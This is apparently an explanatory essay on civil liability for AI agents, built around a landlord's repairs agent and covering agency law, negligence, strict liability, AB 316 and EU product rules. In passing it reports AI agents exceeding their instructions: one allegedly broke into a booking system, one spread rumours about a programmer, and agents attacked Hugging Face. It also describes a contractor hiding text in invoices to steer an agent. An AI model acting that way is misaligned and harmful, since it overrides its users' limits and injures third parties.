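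The statement does not bind any court, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out. It may still influence judges, who have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters. Whittaker adds that the statement does not cover deliberate harm, the formation of contracts by AI or public authorities' use of AI. Because of that last exclusion, it would not settle a dispute over New York City's MyCity chatbot even if English law applied.

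The drafters think a court is likely to treat a chatbot's false statement as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, and less likely to if the business makes clear that the words come from AI and that nobody reviews them. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as the one making the statement. In the landlord's case, the statement would therefore be treated as the landlord's.

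### A rebate and a needless repair

Suppose a tenant's heating has been off for twelve days. The landlord's agent replies in the landlord's name, offering to take €300 off her next rent if she waits another week for an engineer, and she agrees. The agent had no actual authority to make this offer, because its permissions did not include changing rents.

The tenant has a good argument from apparent authority. The landlord told tenants to send their repair requests to the agent and let it write in the landlord's name, and €300 is the sort of sum that a repairs office might offer. Courts in common-law countries usually enforce a promise only if the person who received it gave something in return, and the tenant did so by waiting. If a court accepts the argument, the landlord owes her €300, however carefully it tested the agent.

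Her claim is weaker if the agent announces the rebate and asks for nothing in return. She might then have to argue misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case, where compensation usually covers what she lost by relying on the statement. She might recover €120 if she bought a €120 electric heater because she expected the rebate to cover it, but nothing if the statement didn't change what she did. Moffatt's award happened to equal what the chatbot had promised, but a customer's loss won't always match the promise.

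Neither argument helps a tenant who gets the agent to promise ten years without rent, because nobody could reasonably believe that the landlord had agreed to it. A tenant who tricked the agent into the promise would fail for the same reason. The landlord can protect itself against honest misunderstandings by stating in every reply that only the rent office can change the rent. An instruction in the agent's settings wouldn't protect the landlord in the same way, because the tenant never sees it.

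Now suppose the agent mistakes an old stain in a photograph for a new leak and orders an unnecessary €4,900 roof repair. The contractor does the work and sends the bill. The landlord would almost certainly have to pay, even if it never wanted needless repairs, because the contractor received a normal order through the normal channel. The order was also under the €5,000 limit, and the landlord had given the agent the task of judging which repairs were needed. The landlord would have a better case for refusing to pay if the contractor saw that the roof was sound and replaced the tiles anyway.

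If the job had cost €5,600, the software could have protected the landlord only by stopping the order before it was sent. If it blocked only the payment, the landlord might still owe the money, because a contractor who didn't know about the limit could argue that the agent had apparent authority, especially if the landlord had paid similar bills before.

### Wrongs: why employers' liability fits badly

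Most of the harm that the landlord's agent causes arises outside the contracts it makes, such as when it ranks a leak as routine and someone's furniture gets wet. If a clerk had carelessly done the same in the course of her work, her employer would usually have to pay under vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Vicarious liability has two steps. First, the employee must have committed a legal wrong, for which she is liable herself. The employer then becomes liable too because of its relationship with her and the connection between the wrong and her job. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the UK statement's conclusion that an AI system fails at the first step. The system has no legal personality and can't be liable for anything, so the landlord has no liability to share.

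This can leave tenants worse off when an agent replaces a clerk, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. If the staff's 8 errors a day were careless, the landlord compensated the tenants in full, paying 8 × €800 = €6,400 a day. With the agent, the damage falls to €4,000 a day. But if the landlord chose, tested and monitored the agent with reasonable care, it may owe nothing in negligence, and the tenants would bear the whole €4,000. A promise in the tenancy agreement to pay for late repairs would prevent this, but it would not cover the tenant downstairs if they rent from someone else.

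Some legal scholars want courts to close this gap by treating autonomous machines as agents for vicarious liability, without making them legal persons. The example above is a good reason to consider this proposal. But someone would have to decide what counts as a wrong by a machine, perhaps by asking whether a careful clerk would have made the same mistake. The statement describes current English law and does not take up the proposal.

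Vicarious liability still applies to the people who work with the agent. If the repairs manager carelessly turns off an alert for messages about water, the landlord is liable. This gives injured tenants a reason to look for a careless employee, even when the more important mistake was in how the company designed the work.

The final version of the statement also covers non-delegable duties, which the draft left out. A person who has a non-delegable duty remains responsible for it even after giving the work to someone else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) mentions an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to its patients and the duty of those whose work on a highway endangers its users. In the drafters' example, a hospital trust buys an AI diagnostic tool, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust can't escape liability by blaming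 the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust took on, but it can ask the developer to contribute to the compensation.

How far this reaches isn't clear. According to Mishcon de Reya, the party that owes the duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. But *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the established rule as applying when the contractor who did the work was negligent. If the hospital and the developer were both careful and the tool still missed a tumour, there may be no contractor's negligence for the hospital to answer for.

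Such duties are also rare, and the statement's examples, as these lawyers report them, do not include landlords. A tenant may get much the same protection from her contract. If the landlord promised to repair leaks within a day of hearing about them and took three days, it broke that promise, whether a clerk, a contractor or an AI agent handled the request.

A vendor can also face legal claims over the use of its tool. PYMNTS reports that a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it acted through its tool as an agent of the employers. The court did not rule that Workday had discriminated.

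### What California's AB 316 rules out

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*California AB 316*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that someone else was at fault.

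Here is how the rule would probably apply to a landlord in California whose agent ranked a leak as routine:

| The landlord's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided this by itself, so we are not responsible" | No |
| "The ceiling would have collapsed even if the agent had ranked the leak as urgent" | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would misread this message" | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
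| "The vendor knew about the fault and hid it from us" | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |

The first and third arguments overlap. A landlord can no longer use the agent's independence as an excuse in itself, but it can use the same facts to argue that it had no reason to expect the harm. The landlord in this case would have trouble arguing that, because it already knew that the agent got about five rankings wrong each day.

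The business groups that opposed the bill feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The legislature added the clarification about other defences and evidence in September 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The analysis acknowledges that there were no examples of a defendant winning with the argument the bill would forbid, and it cites Air Canada as a defendant that had tried it.

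AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Baker Botts describes its prohibition as narrow. It does not impose liability without fault or determine whether the landlord, the vendor or the laboratory should pay. A tenant still has to prove her case against whichever of them she sues, but that defendant can no longer argue that the software was to blame instead.

English courts may reach a similar result without a statute. Mandagere reports that the UK statement compares an autonomous AI system with a child. An adult who carelessly leaves matches within a child's reach usually can't escape liability by pointing out that the child chose to light them.

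### How far an AI agent resembles a human one

The comparison with human agents works better for contracts than for wrongs. Apparent authority protects the outsider, who needs to know whether she can rely on what the agent tells her. A contractor with a signed order has the same interest in being paid whether a clerk or an AI agent sent it, and the landlord chose which one to use.

In dealing with wrongs, the law has always relied partly on human agents having their own reasons to behave well. A human agent owes her principal a duty of loyalty, so if a contractor bribes the landlord's clerk to send him work, the landlord can sue both of them. If the contractor instead hides text in his invoices that steers the landlord's AI agent towards him, there is no disloyal employee to sue. A clerk who fears for her job may also call a colleague before ordering an odd repair, but the landlord can't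 count on the threat of a shutdown to make an AI agent careful. Dismissing a careless clerk usually gets rid of her mistakes, but starting a fresh copy of the same AI agent brings its mistakes back.

An employee is also personally liable for her wrongs, while an AI agent can't bear any of the loss. This difference usually has little effect on compensation, because few clerks could pay for the damage to a flooded building and injured people normally pursue the employer anyway. The main effect is that an agent doesn't have personal liability as a reason to be careful.

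If anything, a deployer should answer for more when it uses an AI agent than when it uses a person. A landlord who replaces a clerk with an agent, for example, gives up the care the clerk would have taken on her own account and has to replace it with limits, tests and checks. That argument is about what the law should be, though. Courts in most places still have to apply rules under which the machine commits no wrong of its own.

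The law usually treats an employer as knowing what an employee learns in the course of her job, and this rule carries over easily from human agents to AI agents. Under it, a landlord can't claim not to have known about a leak because the clerk forgot to pass on the message. The US model law on electronic transactions has a similar rule that messages count as received once they reach the system the recipient uses for them, even if no individual is aware of them. On that approach, the tenant who reported a dripping ceiling at nine in the evening had told her landlord about it, although nobody there read her message until the ceiling had collapsed.

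## Carelessness or strict liability: what deployers should have to show

Suppose an AI agent ranks a tenant's leak as routine and her ceiling then collapses. The landlord usually can't defend itself by blaming the machine. But if her tenancy agreement promises no payment and she can't point to a careless employee, she still has to show that the landlord itself was careless. Under strict liability she wouldn't have to, because the landlord, as the agent's deployer, would pay for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. The choice between the two rules matters most for errors that remain after a deployer has taken every sensible precaution, because a rule based on carelessness leaves the tenant to bear those losses.

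### The four steps of a negligence claim

Negligence is carelessness that the law makes people pay for. To win, the tenant has to prove that the landlord owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her a loss.

A landlord's duty of care to its tenants is rarely in doubt. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that English law has required people since 1932 to take reasonable care not to injure those whom their conduct closely affects. The duty is less clear when the injured person is a stranger. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his AI agent for a place in a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer to make room. A court might find that he owed that customer no duty, since asking for a place in a class does not normally hurt anyone.

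A breach means falling below the standard of care, the precautions that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. A court can compare a clerk's decision with what a careful clerk would have done. When an agent makes the decision, the carelessness has to lie in what people did beforehand, such as skipping a test or writing a bad instruction, and the evidence is on the landlord's and the vendor's computers. Courts also have few settled precautions to compare that conduct with. An essay in Noema argues that AI developers are liable only if they leave out a well-established precaution and the victim can prove it would have prevented the injury.

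English courts normally apply a "but for" test for causation, so the tenant must show that her ceiling would probably have survived if the landlord had taken the precaution. This may be hard to show because the agent may rank the same message differently on a second run, and the vendor may have changed the model since. According to Mills & Reeve, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 expects experts to address this by varying the prompts to see how the output changes. This only works if someone kept the original message and can still run the same model.

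English law sometimes relaxes the test for causation. In *Fairchild*, workers had breathed asbestos under several employers, and scientists could not show which exposure caused the cancer, so the House of Lords accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. The drafters see no reason why courts could not do the same for AI. It is much less certain that a court would relax the test when the cause can't be proved because a log is missing, rather than because of the limits of scientific knowledge.

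The tenant can prove her loss of €800 with receipts, but the harm must also have been foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, many of which its user could not foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US law, argues that courts should not excuse a developer merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that deployers ought already to know about this kind of harm from published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions. That category of harm is very broad, so courts will probably want a closer match between the known incident and the actual harm.

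The UK drafters think it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable (Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Much depends on what the system can do and how closely someone supervised it, or should have. The drafters are more lenient toward developers and deployers when others deliberately misuse a system. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that they compare this to the position of a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will stab people but is not usually liable for it.

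### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour. He compared three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where P × L is the expected harm that the precaution would avert.

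Suppose the landlord could have staff review all 1,000 daily requests. At 3 minutes each, that takes 50 hours, or 6.25 reviewers working eight-hour days. At €300 a day for each reviewer,

B = 6.25 × €300 = €1,875 a day.

The agent gets 5 requests a day wrong, and each error does €800 of damage on average. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they prevent 4 of them:

P × L = 4 × €800 = €3,200 a day.

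The review averts €1,325 more than it costs, so a landlord with no other check is careless to leave it out. (If reviewers caught fewer than 47% of the errors, the answer would be the opposite.)

A cheaper precaution can change what counts as careless. Suppose 150 of the requests mention water, and reading only those catches 3 errors a day. The landlord then has to justify each further step by what it adds:

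| Precaution | Extra cost a day | Extra damage averted a day | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the 150 requests that mention water | €281 | €2,400 | Yes |
| Read the other 850 as well | €1,594 | €800 | No |

So the landlord meets the standard by reading 150 messages, but two tenants a day still suffer damage that nobody has to pay for. Rare injuries could change this result. If one error in a thousand also injured someone, at a cost of €1 million, the average error would cost €1,800, and the landlord would have to read the other 850 messages too.

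Courts seldom make such calculations. English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of avoiding it, without putting numbers on them. A deployer often doesn't know P, but it can't use that as a defence if it chose not to test the agent.

### Professionals, and liability for not using AI

Lawyers, doctors and other professionals must use reasonable skill and care, and courts judge them against the practice of competent colleagues. Under the English test, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would accept what she did, provided their opinion has a logical basis (Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*). The UK drafters apply the same standard to work done with AI. Mills & Reeve list ways to fall below it, including failing to understand the system's limits, test it for the task, protect confidential information or keep adequate human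 oversight.

A professional can also be negligent for not using AI, if a competent colleague would have used it and the omission causes foreseeable loss. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the drafters' three examples: a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who checks a huge number of similar transactions without anomaly-detection software, and a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool for reviewing a mass of documents. DAC Beachcroft questions how such a standard will develop when firms differ so much in their resources and use of AI.

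The Hand formula would take this further than the drafters do. If the landlord's staff mishandle 8 requests a day and the agent mishandles 5, keeping the staff costs tenants an extra €2,400 a day, so refusing the agent looks careless even if no other landlord has one. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, rejects that inference for doctors. She argues that they have a duty to adopt or rely on AI only where institutions have endorsed the system and doctors can see enough of how it works to make an informed judgment. She is also concerned that a better average can hide systematic harm to a minority. The landlord's agent, for example, might make fewer errors overall but make most of them on requests from tenants who write in a second language.

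The standard for the agent's own work is less clear. Flenley (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, takes up the legal scholar Philip Morgan's question of whether a court should measure an AI agent's legal work against that of a competent human solicitor or against something else. If the court looks only at whether the law firm chose and checked its software carefully, a client might have to accept a software mistake that would have been negligent if a trainee had made it.

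### Ayres and Balkin: agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that nobody should be able to get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. This would close the gap that opens when a landlord replaces its clerks with AI agents and no longer has the vicarious liability it had for the clerks.

They start from the premise that much of the law depends on what a person intended or knew. A US public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model that generates a false criminal record for a senator has no knowledge or intent. If liability required a guilty mind, the people who built and used the model might escape it altogether.

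Ayres and Balkin propose two ways around this, both of which the law already uses for people and companies. A court can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. In the senator's case, the court would treat the model like a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers had taken reasonable care in testing it and filtering its output.

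Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law is sometimes more lenient with people. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats understood how his words would be taken, because otherwise people might censor themselves for fear of making a mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and won't censor itself out of fear, so they conclude that the reason for the lenient standard doesn't apply to AI speech.

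This works well for the program but less well for its deployer, which may have liberty to protect. A newspaper that uses AI to draft reports on politicians, for example, could drop a true story for fear of liability. Ayres and Balkin keep the ordinary defamation rules for a person who publishes AI output and add a duty to take reasonable steps to check it, but they say less about an agent that publishes by itself. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also doubt that agents can never be treated as acting intentionally. They cite experiments in which agents held on to goals and formed strategies, and they propose that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when AI conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

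This dispute doesn't affect the landlord's case, because negligence never depended on intention. An objective standard also doesn't settle how much the landlord must pay. Ayres and Balkin count negligence, strict liability and a trustee's very high duty as objective standards. They would generally hold AI to whichever of these applies to a human doing the same job.

### The argument for strict liability

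Under English law as the UK drafters describe it, if nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". For the two tenants a day whose errors no reasonable check would have caught, that means on them. (Liability for defective products is an exception, but in England it probably does not reach pure software.)

First, strict liability would spare the tenant from having to prove what the landlord should have done differently. She would only have to show that the agent handled her request and that the late repair ruined her belongings. Under a negligence rule, a sensible tenant may give up even if she has a good case, because an expert who could reconstruct the ranking would probably charge more than the €800 at stake. The *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, adds that judges usually know less about a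 technology than the companies that make it, and so may struggle to decide how much care was enough.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives a different argument, which separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver never pays for the pedestrians he hits, so liability gives him no reason to skip a pointless trip, even though every extra mile adds some risk. Under strict liability, he pays whenever he hits someone, so he drives carefully and also drives less. A taxi company under strict liability adds the cost of accidents to its fares, so people take fewer taxis.

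Suppose the landlord is deciding whether to extend the agent to its oldest buildings. This would save €300 a day in wages, but because the pipes are old, even careful use would cause the tenants €500 of damage a day. Under a negligence rule, a careful landlord doesn't have to pay for that damage, so it gains €300 a day and extends the agent. Under strict liability, it would have to pay and would lose €200 a day, so it doesn't extend the agent.

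One reply is that a court could find it careless to use the agent in those buildings at all, since giving up €300 would prevent €500 of damage. Ayres and Balkin want the law to cover the choice to use AI in the first place. But a court would need to know what each extra use was worth to the landlord, which is much harder to establish than whether anyone read the messages about water. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the landlord, who has the figures.

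Shavell's result also depends on who the victims are. If they are customers who know the risk, they will demand a lower price, and a negligence rule will lead to the right amount of activity too. A tenant might accept an agent in return for cheaper rent, but she would need to know its error rate, and her downstairs neighbour may have no contract with the landlord. When the victims' own level of activity also affects the risk, Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm alone leads both sides to the right amount of activity. This matters less here, since tenants can do little to prevent leaks.

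US law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes as unusual activities that stay highly risky even when people take reasonable care. Storing explosives is the usual example. A repairs agent would hardly qualify, and agents are becoming less unusual as they spread. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to require that an activity be uncommon, because a danger doesn't get smaller when more people create it. For now, courts probably won't adopt his view in AI cases. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful.

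### What strict liability could cost

Applying strict liability only to AI could keep a worse human system in place. Suppose 3 of the staff's 8 daily errors are careless. The landlord pays €2,400 a day for those 3, but strict liability would make it pay €4,000 a day for all 5 of the agent's errors. If the agent saved only €1,000 a day in wages, keeping the staff would be cheaper for the landlord, but three more tenants a day would suffer damage. This distortion would disappear if the landlord also had to pay for its staff's blameless errors, but few advocates of strict liability for AI propose that.

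Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, raises three objections to strict liability for all AI harms. He argues that no current theory of tort law could justify one system for AI and another for everything else, that AI uses vary too much for a single rule (an AI treadmill is much less dangerous than a demolition robot), and that negligence and product liability have long coped with new technologies. He prefers specific legislation for possible catastrophes and insurance for harms that break no legal duty, though relying on insurance would do less for a tenant who can't afford contents cover.

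Small deployers have a different problem, because they may be unable to pay a rare large claim. The woman who lets four flats and gets one request a week would face expected damage of only about €200 a year at the agent's error rate, but a single flood could lead to a €60,000 claim. If she can't pay it, strict liability neither compensates her tenants nor gives her much more reason to be careful. Insurance could replace that risk with a small regular premium, if an insurer will cover her.

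Some of these harms can't yet be priced. An insurer can work out a premium for kitchen fires from decades of claims, but it has no such record for agents that send orders to each other. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would hold back the use of agents if deployers had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This objection is serious, but it also applies to a negligence rule, under which the unpriced risk stays with the tenant, who knows even less about the agent than the insurer does.

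### Rules in between

A court could keep carelessness as the test but make the deployer prove that it took care. This would address the lack of evidence, because the landlord can keep a log much more easily than the tenant can reconstruct one. A US Senate bill of December 2023 on financial AI, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have worked similarly, making a firm liable if its AI broke securities law unless the firm had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Berz thinks that courts in England may already draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls.

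The EU has made only some claims over AI easier to prove. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, presume that a product was defective if the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over AI, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

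For the landlord, the three rules compare as follows, assuming that every tenant who can claim does so:

| Rule | Landlord reads the requests about water (2 errors a day remain) | Landlord reads nothing (5 errors a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays nothing | Pays €2,400 for the 3 errors it should have caught, if the tenants can prove carelessness |
| Reversed burden of proof | Pays nothing if its records show the care it took | Pays the €2,400 unless it can justify having no check |
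| Strict liability | Pays €1,600 | Pays €4,000 |

For ordinary uses, the reversed burden looks like the best of these options. It makes the careless landlord pay without giving the careful one a reason to go back to a worse system. But it does nothing about Shavell's old buildings, and a deployer might learn to produce impressive files without making its agents safe.

Rachum-Twaig (2020) would reduce the uncertainty by setting levels of care in advance. A deployer that fell short of them would be liable, and one that met them would face only the ordinary law. For a repairs agent, the list might include keeping every message, testing each new version on old requests and having a person read any message about water. Small deployers would know what to do, but the list would need frequent updating.

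Others would reserve strict liability for high-risk uses. The Future of Life Institute took that position in 2022, following an EU expert group and the European Parliament, but it also wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI systems. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so that rule would now impose strict liability for almost all agents. A narrower rule could depend on what the agent does. The landlord might be strictly liable for an agent that can shut off gas or heating, but liable only for carelessness when an agent books a painter.

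### The Harvard proposal: Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have borrowed a scheme from medieval English animal law that sorts agents by danger and by ownership. They place an agent according to how much harm it can do and whether it is "domesticated", meaning that it answers to an identifiable person or company. The examples are Weinstock's, from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026):

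| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

Owners would be responsible for both "Pomeranian" and "pit bull" agents, with closer regulation of the pit bulls. For agents without an owner, the three want rules that keep dangerous agents away from anything important. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, so a bank's website could block any agent without a tag. If nobody can trace an agent to a person, he would consider letting people sue the agent itself, much as they sue a corporation, and paying victims from an industry insurance pool or a government fund (Harvard Magazine).

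The scheme doesn't say exactly when an owner should pay without fault, but the common law on animals could supply a rule. Traditionally, a tiger's keeper is strictly liable for the harm it does, while a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if he knew that the dog was dangerous. Similarly, the landlord would pay for any damage from a drip once it knew that its agent underrates drips, whatever precautions it had taken. This is stricter than negligence, but, as with dogs, an owner may prefer not to find out about the danger, so the rule would also have to cover what testing would have shown.

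Wild agents may also be rarer than the examples suggest. The fox appears to be the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, and that agent had an owner, who stayed anonymous. This is a good argument for making agents' owners identifiable, but not for creating a new kind of legal person. Harvard Magazine treats the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario, yet OpenAI was running those agents itself. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over that incident and other alleged attacks, claiming that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state could easily identify a defendant, but it will have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

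## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

Building and using one AI agent may involve several parties, each of which can plausibly blame another. In the landlord's case, a laboratory trained the model, a vendor built the agent, the landlord deployed it and a tenant wrote the message that the agent misread. The law firm Dickinson Wright's guide for businesses, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), adds the employee who starts an agent without telling the IT or legal department, and Axios adds the cloud provider that hosts the model.

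### Who can prevent the loss, and who can spread it

Under one widely used principle, a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. If nobody can prevent it at a reasonable cost, it should fall on whoever can best insure it or spread it over many people. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed much of this reasoning in 1970 and called the party who can prevent a loss most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". That party need not deserve blame, because the aim is to reduce accidents and make the remaining ones easier to bear.

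The landlord's agent makes five errors a day, and the landlord can catch three of them by paying staff €281 a day to read every message that mentions water. Suppose the vendor could catch the same three by making the agent ask the tenant how fast the water is coming in. Building and maintaining this follow-up question costs the vendor €1,000 a day, however many customers it has. If the landlord is the only customer, reading the messages is cheaper. If the vendor has 40 customers of the same size, the question costs €25 a day per customer, so the vendor should fix the problem.

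A vendor may not pay for the question if somebody else pays for the damage. With 40 customers, the question would prevent €96,000 of damage a day, but a vendor that bears only 1% of that damage would spend €1,000 to save €960. *Delegation Rights* reaches the same conclusion with an economic model, in which agent providers invest too little in safety when platforms or outsiders bear part of the harm.

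The other two errors, which are too expensive to prevent, cost €1,600 a day, or €584,000 a year. If the landlord has 90,000 homes, it can cover this by adding about €6.50 a year to each rent, which is much easier for a tenant to bear than an unexpected loss of €800. Tenants could also spread the loss by buying contents insurance, but their premiums would give the landlord no reason to look for a better agent.

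The full division might look like this:

| Party | What it should bear | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | €22,400, if an unannounced model update raises the errors from 5 to 9 a day for a week | Only the laboratory knew that the model was changing |
| Vendor | €2,400 a day for the three errors about water | It can fix them for all its customers at once |
| Landlord | €1,600 a day for the other two errors | It can spread the cost over all its tenants |
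| Tenant | The price of a laptop that she left under a drip for two days | She could have moved it |

A tenant shouldn't have to work out these shares before she gets her €800. Under joint and several liability, she could claim the whole sum from any one liable party, which could then recover their shares from the others.

### What the EU's revised product rules change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defects in products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so an injured person no longer has to argue about whether an AI agent counts as a product.

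In the landlord's case, the vendor is the manufacturer. The laboratory may also be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. Both remain responsible for their updates. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This matters because many agents run on American models.

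Only human beings can claim, and only for certain losses: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. The tenant could therefore claim for her sofa, but the landlord couldn't claim for its ceiling. Nobody could use the directive to recover money from a bad trade or damages for a breach of privacy. The new rules are a clear improvement for small claims. Germany's old law, for example, made the victim bear the first €500 of property damage, so the tenant would have recovered only €300.

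Her harder task is to show a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the public isn't entitled to a repairs agent that never makes a mistake. She has a good argument over the water messages if the vendor left out a simple question that would have caught the problem. Her argument is much weaker for the two errors that no reasonable design would have prevented, especially if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. So although lawyers call this liability strict, it probably wouldn't shift the remaining €1,600 a day to the vendor.

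The vendor might also argue that a wrong ranking is only bad information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. An agent that sends out contractors, or fails to, seems more like a faulty alarm than a newspaper, but no court is known to have decided this question.

The landlord isn't liable under the directive merely for deploying the agent. It could become liable as a manufacturer in the following ways:

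- It builds its own agent, even if only for its own use.
- It puts its own name on the vendor's agent and presents itself as the maker.
- It substantially modifies the agent outside the vendor's control, in a way that the vendor's risk assessment did not foresee and that adds to the danger.

Choosing a spending limit from the vendor's menu would hardly count as a substantial modification. Connecting the agent to the gas shut-off valves might well count, because a ranking error could then leave a block without heating.

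A directive takes effect through national laws, so a tenant's rights depend on what her country has enacted. If it missed the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but she generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the directive lets member states remove this defence under certain conditions. A case about behaviour that no test had revealed could therefore be decided differently in different countries.

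The directive leaves another gap because it exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds a paid agent on an exempt model, an injured person can still claim from the vendor. But if an individual runs a free open-source agent at home and it injures someone, the injured person may have no manufacturer to sue.

The United States has no equivalent statute. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead in 2025, which suggests that courts may treat AI as a product before Congress acts. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would classify AI systems as products by law, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans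 to Bring Liability Claims*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies can agree among themselves to divide a loss differently from how the law would divide it. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The firm sees the law and contract terms moving in opposite directions, with customers caught between them.

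Suppose the landlord compensates its tenants for the three errors a day about water and bills the vendor €876,000 a year. The contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, here €120,000, so the landlord bears the remaining €756,000. If the vendor accepted terms like those Dickinson Wright describes, it can't recover its €120,000 from the laboratory. The landlord therefore bears most of the loss, although the vendor could have prevented it for €25 a day per customer.

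A cap can be fair. A large landlord might accept one in return for a lower price, knowing that it can insure the risk more cheaply than a small vendor can. This works if the landlord knows the error rate and has some choice of supplier. But most widely used agents run on models from the same three companies, so if those companies adopt similar terms, a customer who refuses one company's terms may find much the same terms elsewhere.

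The provider's terms do not bind the tenant downstairs, because she never agreed to them and a contract normally creates duties only for the people who made it. She can still sue the vendor or the laboratory for negligence, and the EU directive forbids manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person.

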